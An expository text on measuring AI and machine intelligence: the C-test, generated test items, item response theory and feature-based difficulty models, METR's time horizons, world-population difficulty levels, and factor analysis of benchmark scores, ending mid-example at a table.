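Hernández-Orallo developed the C-test, short for "comprehension test", in the late 1990s and returned to it in *C-tests revisited* (2015). The test derives its items from the theory of computation. Like many IQ tests, it asks people to continue a series of letters, but each series comes from a program rather than a psychologist. The program runs on a universal machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. For example, one program might write "a", then repeatedly move three letters along the alphabet and write that letter, which produces a, d, g, j and so on.

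Many series generated this way would make unfair questions. For example, a, b, d could continue with g, if the steps between letters grow by one each time, or with h, if each letter's position in the alphabet is double the previous one. The C-test therefore keeps a series only if no other rule that explains every letter is similar in complexity to the shortest one. According to *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010), this filter reduces the ambiguity but does not completely remove it. The filter also makes the test depend less on which universal machine the evaluator chose.

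The next step is to grade the series. The Kolmogorov complexity of a series is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. Legg and Hutter used this measure for their weights. The string 1010101010101010 has a low complexity for its length because a program can print "10" eight times, while a typical string of 16 coin tosses has no such shortcut. The value depends on the machine that runs the program, but the values for any two machines differ by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the string. A more serious problem is that no procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string.

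The C-test uses a variant of a related measure, Levin's Kt, which also counts the time a program takes:

Kt(x) = min { l(p) + log₂ time(p, x) }, over all programs p that output x.

Here l(p) is the length of the program in bits and time(p, x) is the number of steps it needs to produce x. Suppose only two programs output a certain series. One is 20 bits long and takes 1,024 steps, for a total of 20 + 10 = 30. The other is 25 bits long and takes 8 steps, for a total of 25 + 3 = 28. The series has a Kolmogorov complexity of 20, which does not count time, but a Kt of 28. Kt is computable because any known program for the series limits the search. A program with a total below 28 would have to be shorter than 28 bits and finish in fewer than 2²⁸ steps, so there are only finitely many programs to try, each for a limited number of steps.

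Hernández-Orallo published these three examples:

| Complexity | Series | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j, ... | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x, ... | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, ... | d |

The series of complexity 9 moves three places at a time. The series of complexity 12 interleaves a, z, y, x, which runs backwards, with a, c, e, g, which skips every other letter. In the series of complexity 14, a group of four letters seems to move one place along the alphabet each time, so d, b, c, c becomes e, c, d, d. The opening group is printed as c, a, b, without the second b that this rule requires. This is probably a misprint, since the published answer fits the rule.

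The score combines results from all levels of complexity:

I(π) = Σ hᵉ · (share of the series of complexity h that π solves), with the sum running over the levels h.

The exponent e sets how much more the harder levels count. Suppose a test has only levels 9, 12 and 14. Maria solves 100%, 50% and 25% of the series at these levels, and Tom solves 60%, 60% and 50%. With e = 0, all levels count equally and Maria wins by 1.75 to 1.70. With e = 1, Tom wins by 19.6 to 18.5.

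People who took the test solved fewer of the more complex series, and those who did well also tended to do well on a conventional IQ test. Hernández-Orallo calls these results preliminary. The link with complexity is more surprising than the link with IQ, because the series were graded for complexity without any data on how people had done, whereas many IQ tests contain the same type of question.

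He had planned to give the C-test to machines too, but the Perl program that passed IQ tests in 2003 undermined the idea. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) take the program's success to mean that fairly simple algorithms could also do well on the C-test.

### A small generator for letter series

A generator of this kind is easy to build. It can start with any of the 26 letters and move forward by a fixed step of one to five places, returning to a after z. This makes 26 × 5 = 130 simple series, such as c, f, i, l, which continues with o. Interleaving any two of them, including a series with itself, makes 130 × 130 = 16,900 more. For example, c, f, i and m, n, o combine into c, m, f, n, i, o, which continues with l.

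A program can solve the simple series by adding the difference between the last two letters to the last letter. It can solve the interleaved series by applying the same rule to every other letter. In c, m, f, n, i, o, it ignores the m, n and o, finds that i is three places after f, and moves three more places to l. This second program also solves all the simple series. The generator now has 131 times as many items, but a program that solves them all is hardly longer than one that solves only the simple series.

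Of the 16,900 interleaved combinations, 52 reproduce one of the simple series. For example, interleaving a, c, e with b, d, f gives a, b, c, d, e, f. Far more items are redundant if the generator always shows six letters and asks for the seventh, because the answer always comes from the series in the odd-numbered places and the other series has no effect on it. The 16,900 items then contain only 130 different problems, each with 130 different distractions. Varying the number of letters shown fixes this.

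The larger set also tests whether a person can notice that there are two series and keep track of both, and the published examples suggest that interleaving raises complexity. *From Tasks to Tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2017) names diversity, difficulty and discriminating power as grounds for choosing items. By those standards, interleaving adds difficulty but very little diversity. More items also make the score more precise, but only as an estimate of skill at one type of letter series. If a system solves half of 100 random items, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, and with 10,000 items it is about one point. A broader test needs other kinds of rules, such as steps that grow (a, b, d, g, k), and a test of reasoning needs many items that don't involve letter series.

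### From series to environments

The C-test also does not test how well the test-taker acts. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's 2010 paper replaces the series with interactive environments. In each round, the test-taker receives a reward and an observation and then chooses an action. In one example, a chimpanzee sees a ball in one of three cells and gets a banana if it presses the button for that cell. Since rewards take the place of instructions, a child, an ape or a program could take the same test through a suitable interface. Doing well can require planning, attention and memory as well as spotting patterns.

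Most randomly generated environments are of little use. According to Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's slides on *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), the 256 environments with a complexity of up to 8 bits have a combined probability of 0.996 under Legg and Hutter's weights, so almost the entire score would come from them. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) explain in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* that many environments also do not distinguish between test-takers. Some always give the same reward, and others give rewards at random. Even a complex environment may be easy if the test-taker never reaches its complex parts.

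They therefore set two conditions. An environment must be reward-sensitive, meaning that at every point the test-taker's actions can still affect the rewards. It must also be balanced, meaning that random actions earn an average reward of zero on a scale from −1 to 1. Generating environments freely and discarding those that fail either condition would take a lot of computation, and might even be uncomputable, so they designed a class of environments that all meet both conditions.

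### People and Q-learning on the same test

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues used a simplified version of this test to compare people with the Q-learning algorithm. Each environment had three to nine connected cells. Two figures called Good and Evil moved in repeating patterns and left positive and negative rewards, respectively, in the cells they visited. The test-taker could see both figures but had to work out which was which.

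The participants were 20 PhD students, researchers and teachers from a university department. Each went through seven environments, with 350 moves in total, and Q-learning went through the same seven. The participants saw coloured squares and neutral symbols on a screen. The researchers avoided hints such as a skull and crossbones for Evil, which would have helped people but not the algorithm.

The people earned an average reward of 0.237 and Q-learning earned 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.506). Although Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wondered whether their sample was too small, a larger one would probably not have shown a big lead for people on the same test. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the people's advantage of roughly −0.09 to +0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1.

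The researchers estimated each environment's complexity by compressing the movement pattern of Good and Evil and measuring the length of the result. Both groups earned less as complexity increased, with a correlation of −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning. The researchers still concluded that the test had missed the real difference between people and Q-learning, because they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent.

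Part of the explanation may be that the researchers chose Q-learning's two settings by trying 400 combinations, each for 1,000 sessions in random environments, while the people had only the instructions. They admit that this helped the algorithm, but they suspect that the choice of environments was a more basic problem. Good and Evil followed fixed patterns and never reacted to anything, so people had little chance to use what they already knew or to deal with someone else's intentions.

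Hernández-Orallo points out that a random environment is extremely unlikely to show any social behaviour, which is a distinctive part of human intelligence. An evaluator could generate millions of them without getting one in which an agent gains by bargaining or by deceiving a rival.

One response is to deliberately generate environments that contain other agents, as in the proposed Darwin-Wallace distribution. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, took up this idea and studied how well several learning algorithms cooperated and competed with agents of different intelligence. The drawback is that the results then depend on the other agents, as they do in chess. Designers can also build rich environments by hand, like the games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, but then they lose the unlimited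 supply of new items.

### Templates in education and AI

Educational testers began generating items because exam questions are expensive to write and they leak. Susan Embretson, an American psychologist, described one method in *A cognitive design system approach to generating valid tests* (1998). She used a psychological theory of how people solve puzzles in which they complete a grid of shapes to specify new puzzles by the number and kind of rules in each. The theory also predicted how hard the puzzles would be.

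Mark Gierl, a Canadian specialist in educational measurement, and his colleagues generate test items from templates called item models. For a medical exam, experts first set out what a doctor needs to know to make a particular diagnosis. They then write a question in which details such as the patient's age and symptoms can vary, and a program fills in the combinations that make medical sense. One model can yield more than a thousand questions.

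These methods have an advantage over the C-test because experts decide in advance what each item should measure. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe called items generated from cognitive theory promising, though in 2010 mainstream testing had not fully adopted them. But the methods rely on the test-takers being human. A student who can diagnose many different patients generated from one template has probably learned some medicine that will be useful elsewhere, whereas a program could have learned only the template.

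Researchers began testing language models with templates partly because they worried that models had memorised the benchmarks. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple took 100 problems from GSM8K, a well-known benchmark of school mathematics word problems, and turned them into templates with changeable names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each, and most of the models they tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals. In a separate set, they added a statement that sounded relevant but had no effect on the answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 65%.

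Those figures are for 2024 models and are weak evidence about today's. Comparing an original problem with its variants is still useful, because a model that has memorised the original should do worse on the variants. A lower score on the variants doesn't prove memorisation, though, since new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. The 5,000 items also aren't 5,000 independent samples of school mathematics, because they came from 100 problems. If those 100 leave out geometry, for example, so do all their variants.

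More recent collections are broader. *Reasoning Gym* (2025), by Zafir Stojanovski and colleagues, contains over 100 generators for subjects such as algebra, logic and games. Each comes with a program that checks the answers, and users can adjust the complexity of the items. This range adds much more diversity than generating more versions of the same problem, although people still decided which generators to write.

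In 2026, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues returned to something closer to the C-test with *SuperARC*, which tests leading AI models on increasingly complex problems based on the mathematics of randomness and optimal inference. Its items depend less on human culture because they avoid questions that rely on what people would expect as an answer. But this approach revives an old dispute, set out by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe in 2010, over whether finding patterns is all there is to intelligence. Critics said that some people whom everyone considers intelligent excel only at particular abilities. Supporters replied that finding a pattern already takes memory, to store and compare observations, and deduction, to check whether a possible rule is consistent with them.

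### Training on the generator

A generator that checks answers automatically is as useful for training as for testing, and *Reasoning Gym* was designed with training in mind. Developers can give a model millions of items and reward every right answer. When an evaluator then runs the same generator, the items are new to the model but their type is familiar. A model that has practised on a million interleaved letter series may have learned to look at every other letter. Its score on new series will measure that skill fairly but will be very weak evidence of general reasoning.

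Keeping the test items secret hides only which items of a known type will come up, so developers can still train a model on that type. An evaluator can instead keep whole generators secret, or train a model on some generators and test it on others. The second method shows directly whether the training carries over to new kinds of problem, but someone has to judge how different the generators are. In a software library, simple and interleaved letter series could easily count as two generators, even though one short rule solves both.

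## How difficulty models say in advance how hard an item is

A generator can produce 1,000 new letter series in a second, but a system's score on them means little unless the evaluator knows how many are hard. To forecast the system's results on other series, the evaluator therefore needs an estimate of how hard each one is before the system attempts it.

At a minimum, a system's success rate should not rise as measured difficulty rises. Suppose two systems each solve about 56% of a test that has equal numbers of items at each of four difficulty levels.

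| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| Y | 40% | 70% | 50% | 65% |

X succeeds on most items up to level 2 and would probably fail nearly everything at level 5. Y's results don't support a similar prediction. If there are enough items at each level to rule out chance, either the levels don't reflect what makes items hard for Y, or Y has something like stored answers to some of the harder ones. Whether a scale meets the condition therefore depends on the system being tested, and a scale that meets it for people may not meet it for a machine.

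A flat line also meets the condition, but it is useless for forecasting. The number of digits is a good measure of how hard a multiplication is for people. But a pocket calculator gets two-digit and four-digit multiplications right equally often, so the number of digits doesn't help predict whether it will be right until the answer is too long for the display.

### Difficulty from past results

The obvious way to find out how hard an item is is to look at who has got it right. The share of wrong answers is a crude measure, though, because an item looks easy if mostly strong systems attempted it. Item response theory deals with this by estimating the difficulty of the items and the ability of the systems together. Its three-parameter formula gives the chance of a correct answer as

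P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the system's ability and b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. The guessing rate, c, is the chance that a system with very little ability gets the item right, and is often about 0.25 for a question with four options. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the item's difficulty.

If an item has discrimination 1.5, difficulty 3 and guessing rate 0.1, a system of ability 2 has a chance of answering correctly of 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(1.5 × (3 − 2))), or about 0.26. The table compares this item with one that differs only in discrimination.

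| Ability | Chance of success, discrimination 1.5 | Chance of success, discrimination 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

When a system's ability is 3, equal to the item's difficulty, its chance of success is halfway between the guessing rate and 1. The item with lower discrimination is less informative because weak and strong systems do almost equally well on it.

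Software estimates all these numbers from the recorded answers, trying different values until those answers become as probable as possible. With the values above, there is about a 0.62 chance that a system of ability 4 solves the first item and a system of ability 2 fails it (0.84 × 0.74). The chance of the reverse is about 0.04. If the reverse kept happening, the software would have to change its estimates of the systems, the item or both.

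This procedure cannot estimate the difficulty of an item that nobody has attempted. The formula represents difficulty as a number b, which the software has to estimate from answers, and contains no information about the item's content. Without answers, every value of b fits the data equally well. If the new item had the same discrimination and guessing rate as before, a system of ability 3 would have a 96% chance of solving it at difficulty 1 and a 14% chance at difficulty 5, and the evaluator would have no basis for choosing between those forecasts.

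The difficulty of items that every system has failed is also hard to estimate, because the answers show only that the items are very hard. Testing each new item on a hundred other systems first would be expensive when a generator produces thousands a day, and it would expose the items before the real test.

### Difficulty from an item's features

The linear logistic test model replaces the separate difficulty of each item with a sum. The Austrian psychologist Gerhard Fischer presented it in *The linear logistic test model as an instrument in educational research* (1973), where he applied it to calculus problems and the rules that students needed to solve them. The difficulty of an item is

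b = w₀ + w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + ...

Each q records a feature of the item, such as how many times it requires a certain rule, and each w is how much that feature adds to the difficulty. w₀ is the difficulty of an item with none of the features.

The letter series show how this works. Suppose an evaluator has results on 200 old series and estimates that a plain series moving forward one place at a time has a difficulty of 0.4. Interleaving two series adds 1.5, running one of them backwards adds 0.8, and each place by which a step exceeds one adds 0.1. The evaluator now generates a series that nobody has seen: z, b, w, d, t, f. It interleaves z, w, t, which runs backwards three places at a time, with b, d, f, which runs forwards two places at a time. The steps exceed one by two places and one place, so the predicted difficulty is

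0.4 + 1.5 + 0.8 + (3 × 0.1) = 3.0.

Fischer's model uses a simple version of the curve, with no guessing and a discrimination of 1 for every item. A system of ability 4 therefore has a chance of 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%, of answering q correctly.

The evaluator estimates the weights by comparing items that differ in their features. If systems of ability 2 solve 83% of plain series and 52% of series that differ only in being interleaved, interleaving adds 1.5 to an item's difficulty. The evaluator estimates only four numbers from the 200 old items, instead of 200 difficulties, and can then predict the difficulty of any number of new items without testing systems on them.

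The model relies on the strong assumption that the listed features account for all of the difficulty and that their effects add up. For example, interleaving a, c, e with b, d, f gives a, b, c, d, e, f, and the model would add 1.5 for interleaving even though the result is the start of the alphabet. An evaluator can find such mistakes by estimating the weights from half of the old items and predicting the difficulty of the other half.

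The weights also depend on who took the test. Interleaving makes a series harder for people because they have to keep track of two patterns, but it makes no difference to a program that always looks at every other letter, so its weight for that program should be zero. The C-test avoids fitted weights by using a single feature, computational complexity, but complexity may not be what makes items hard for a particular system.

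When a program generates letter series, evaluators know the features of each series because the program set them. For a question in ordinary language, somebody has to identify the features, for instance by rating how much of each ability the question requires. Software projects are even harder to break down into features, and evaluators have used a much simpler measure for them.

### Difficulty from the time people need

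METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, took people seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation took nine minutes, and making a tool for testing financial trades run much faster took eight hours.

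The researchers timed professionals with about five years' experience on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. For 21 tasks they had no successful timings to use and estimated the time themselves. They ran each AI agent, a model with tools for acting on a computer, about eight times on each task and fitted the curve

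p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β is the slope. The agent's 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms of time, going from one minute to two minutes counts as much as going from one hour to two hours.

With a slope of 1, the formula simplifies to p = h / (h + t). An agent with a time horizon of 2 hours has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task, a 50% chance on a 2-hour task and a 20% chance on an 8-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 30 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons.

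The curve closely resembles the one in item response theory, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. But the difficulty is based on how long people take, so an evaluator can rate a new task's difficulty before any AI system attempts it. METR also fits a separate curve for each agent, so adding a new model to the data does not change the estimates for the others.

Human time met the minimum condition, at least on average, because the models completed tasks less often the longer those tasks took people. The estimated time horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months.

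Progress has since been faster. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January and estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

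### How precise the time horizons are

The estimate for a single model is much less certain than the trend. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because there were few very long tasks and the human times for them were more often guesses than those for shorter tasks.

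The estimates depend heavily on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task set, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, with no change to the models. In a separate note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR suspects that this is because a handful of tasks have a lot of influence. Opus 4.6 did especially well on a few long machine learning tasks that happened to be public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, which makes it less likely that the model had seen the answers.

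The shape of the curve also matters, and can make a single number for a model's level go down when its performance improves. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there make the whole curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. With those failures removed, the curve became steeper and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

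Human times are also rough measurements. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of the true task length, and 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. Many of the longest recorded times are likely too high, which probably inflates the horizons of the best models. Other errors make horizons too low. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so claims about the pace of progress on these tasks are more reliable than claims about any one model's horizon.

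Difficulty measured in human time also depends on whose time is used. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to make real repairs to METR's own software. A repair that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. The agents' results matched the predictions based on contractors' times but were worse than those based on maintainers' times. A 2-hour horizon therefore does not show that an agent can do tasks that take experienced staff two hours.

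METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that a time horizon is not the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A time horizon also does not apply to all intellectual work. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, and its own tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In May 2026 it added that horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its task set at the time. The tasks in the November update are longer, but Faisal reports that most of their human completion times are estimates.

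Some evidence from real work suggests that tidiness matters. Faisal describes the writer Ramez Naam's analysis of internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published. Naam estimated that the 80% horizon on real tasks was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Human time can still be a good measure of difficulty within each set of tasks, but an hour of untidy work is evidently harder for a model than an hour of tidy work.

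### Tasks that take people equally long

METR also gives an example of how much human completion time misses about a task's difficulty. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, rather than succeeding about half the time on each. For most of these tasks, the outcome depended little on chance and mostly on something about the task other than how long it takes people.

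Different models also tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models. This is partly because long tasks are hard for all models, but tasks that take humans the same time also vary widely in how hard they are for models. The researchers scored tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the environment changes while the agent is working. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. In Fischer's model, messiness would be a second feature with its own weight.

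Even on average, difficulty for AI rises unevenly with the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, applied item response theory to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and estimated from the data how human time converts into difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and outside that range it rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The fitted model also predicted results better than one using METR's assumption of a straight line.

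Timing people is slow and expensive, particularly for tasks that take days. *BRIDGE* (2026) instead predicts human times for new benchmarks from models' results. It uses those results to derive each task's difficulty, then converts difficulty into time using tasks whose human times are known. Evaluators don't have to time people on every benchmark, but models have to attempt the tasks first, so the method could not be used to estimate the difficulty of an item that no model has tried.

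### Levels based on the world's population

The time a person needs is a better measure of difficulty for a software project than for a vocabulary question, which a person either can or cannot answer. For such questions, an evaluator can instead use the share of people who would answer correctly. The "human level" on a benchmark usually comes from whoever was available, often students or crowd workers, and would change with a different group.

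Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to use the whole world's population as the reference. They define the level of an item as

L = −log_B(p),

where p is the share of the world's people who would answer it correctly and B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, an item that one person in ten can solve is at level 1, and an item that one in a thousand can solve is at level 3. The levels then have the same meaning for every ability, so an evaluator can compare a system's level in reasoning with its level in knowledge.

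Nobody has given such items to a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues started with results from five sources, including international school tests, a public set of reasoning tests and a large British health study. They then asked language models to convert each result into an estimate for the whole world, allowing for differences in age, schooling, language and how much people forget after leaving school.

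To check this step, the researchers gave the language models the results of one subgroup, such as younger participants, and asked them to predict the result for everyone who took the test. On the reasoning tests, the predictions were off by only 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points for the subgroup's unadjusted success rate. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the predictions were off by 12 to 16 points. Their correlation with the true figures was about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted rates, so the models' adjustments apparently made the estimates worse. The extrapolation that matters is from these samples to the whole world, which is a much larger step, and there are no true figures to check it against.

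Romero and colleagues then compared the estimated shares with the levels, from 0 to 5, that a language model had assigned to the same items using ADeLe's written criteria. The original scales assumed a base of 10, meaning that each extra level divides the share of people who succeed by 10. The estimates suggest a base of about 32 for volume (the amount of material an item requires someone to work through) and about 5 for knowledge. Going up two levels therefore divides the share by about 1,000 for volume, but only by about 26 for knowledge. Someone who compared the raw levels would overrate a system's knowledge relative to its ability to handle volume.

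For comprehension and spatial reasoning, the base was about 1, which means that higher-level items were hardly any harder for people. For understanding other people's minds, higher-level items came out easier, which violates the minimum condition. Romero and colleagues think this is probably because they had few high-level items of this kind. Until someone tests more of them, a high level on that scale is not good evidence that an item is difficult.

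These bases come from estimates of how people would do, and they apply to machines only if the same items are hard for people and machines. The paper sometimes describes them as if they showed how quickly items become harder for a language model.

### Where human and machine difficulty diverge

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) gives some support for that assumption. The researchers tested several families of language models on five kinds of problem, including additions and anagrams. They measured difficulty by features such as the number of carries in an addition or letters in an anagram, and also checked which items people found hard. The models did worse on the items that were harder for people, so the minimum condition held overall.

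Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found no level of difficulty low enough for users to rely completely on the models they tested. The larger, more heavily trained models had improved more on hard items than on easy ones. A person who has just solved a hard addition will almost certainly solve an easy one, but it was unsafe to assume this of the models. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so their error rates are no guide to those of current systems.

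*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) similarly notes that some tasks that would take people an extremely long time are quick for AI, while some simple problems of spatial reasoning or intuitive physics are hard for it. A single curve of success against human time therefore can't represent both kinds of task well.

A difficulty model based only on human time or on the share of people who succeed would rate those simple spatial problems as very easy and predict almost no errors on them. Suppose a test has 500 questions that nearly everyone answers correctly, and 100 of them depend on judging positions in a picture. A system that gets 80% of the picture questions and 99% of the others right would make about 24 errors, 20 of them on the picture questions. A difficulty model that also recorded whether a question depends on a picture could predict where most of those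 errors would occur. The world-population levels do not cover picture questions, because Romero and colleagues excluded every item that required visual material.

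## Estimating abilities from the results of many systems

An evaluator who suspects that picture questions require a separate ability can look for evidence in a table of results. If the systems that do well on one set of picture questions also do well on other sets, but are no better than usual at arithmetic, the two kinds of question probably require different abilities. Factor analysis and principal component analysis can find such patterns without the evaluator specifying the abilities beforehand, but both methods need results from many systems.

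### From a table of scores to a few factors

The table has a row for each system and a column for each benchmark. The analyst first rescales every column so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread, is 1. A score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average score on that benchmark among the systems in the table. The analyst then calculates the correlation between every pair of columns.

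Factor analysis assumes that a few unobserved factors produce these correlations. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes the model as

x = Lf + e.

Here x is the list of one system's scores and f is the list of its levels on the factors. L contains the factor loadings, one for each pair of benchmark and factor. A loading is how many standard deviations a benchmark score rises when the factor rises by one standard deviation and the other factors stay the same. The remainder, e, covers measurement error and anything specific to one benchmark.

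Suppose a single factor has loadings of 0.9 on a maths benchmark, 0.8 on a coding benchmark and 0.6 on a trivia benchmark. A system that is two standard deviations above average on the factor should be 1.8 standard deviations above average in maths but only 1.2 in trivia. With one factor, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so maths and coding correlate at 0.72, maths and trivia at 0.54, and coding and trivia at 0.48.

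The analyst knows only the correlations and has to calculate the loadings from them. The square of the maths loading is 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. With more benchmarks, no set of loadings will reproduce every correlation exactly, so the analyst uses software to search for the set that fits best.

A squared loading is the share of the variance in a benchmark's scores that the factor explains. In this example the shares are 81%, 64% and 36%, or about 60% on average.

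Principal component analysis has no error term. It finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across systems, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variance as possible. In the example, the first component accounts for 72% of the variance and the factor for 60%, because the component also includes some of the variance specific to each benchmark. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, prefers factor analysis for this reason.

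The analyst still has to decide how many factors to keep. One common rule, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than the matching factor in random tables of the same size. Other rules keep more factors. When there are several factors, many different sets of loadings fit the data equally well, so the analyst picks one that is easy to interpret. Finally, the analyst looks at which benchmarks load on each factor and gives it a name such as "reasoning".

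### One, two or three factors

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) ran the first study of this kind on language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They found three factors in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of tests. They named these factors comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning, which explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance respectively. GSM8K, the benchmark of school maths problems, had a loading of 0.96 on reasoning and 0.04 on comprehension. Summarising BBC articles had a loading of −0.09 on reasoning and 0.91 on comprehension.

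A second statistical method gave nearly the same grouping, but the sample was small and the statistical model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards. The reasoning factor also mostly reflects how two closely related models differed from the other 27. These two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.6 and 3.1 on it, and no other model scored much above 1.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used a much larger sample. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, removed near-copies and kept 591, with results on 12 tests. They expected to find four of the broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence, but Kearns reports that no acceptable statistical model separated the tests into those four. Ilić and Gignac instead found a general factor with an average loading of 0.81, which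 explained about 66% of the variance, and a smaller factor for knowledge, reading and writing. An earlier version of the study, by Ilić alone, reported only the general factor.

In 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, applied principal component analysis to newer models' scores in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The first component captured about half the variance and gave positive weight to every benchmark that contributed much to it. The second component, barely larger than chance would produce, gave positive weight to tasks in which a model operates a computer and negative weight to video questions and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness". Many scores were missing, and the analysis filled them in with estimates from similar cases, which may have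 made the pattern look tidier than it was.

The first two studies cover models from early 2024 or before, so their factors do not describe current systems. The studies also conflict less than their numbers of factors suggest. The three factors that Burnell and colleagues found have correlations of 0.22 to 0.51, so a general factor could underlie all three. The number of factors also depends on the rule for deciding which to keep. Zhu mentions a 2026 study that used a more permissive rule and found eight factors in the results of 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

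A factor is a way in which the systems in the table differ on several benchmarks at once, so it would be a mistake to treat the number of factors as the number of abilities. The ADeLe Team consider it inconsistent to say that language models have only one to three abilities and also that their abilities are "jagged", with surprising strengths and weaknesses. But finding only a few factors is compatible with jaggedness, because if one component captures half the variance, the other half could still include many such strengths and weaknesses.

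A large first factor also does not show that a single ability causes it. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

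### How the choice of systems creates a factor

Suppose that systems take two reading tests and two maths tests, with these results:

| System | Reading test 1 | Reading test 2 | Maths test 1 | Maths test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 85 | 80 | 85 |
| Q | 90 | 85 | 60 | 65 |
| R | 90 | 85 | 40 | 45 |
| S | 90 | 85 | 20 | 25 |
| T | 40 | 35 | 60 | 65 |
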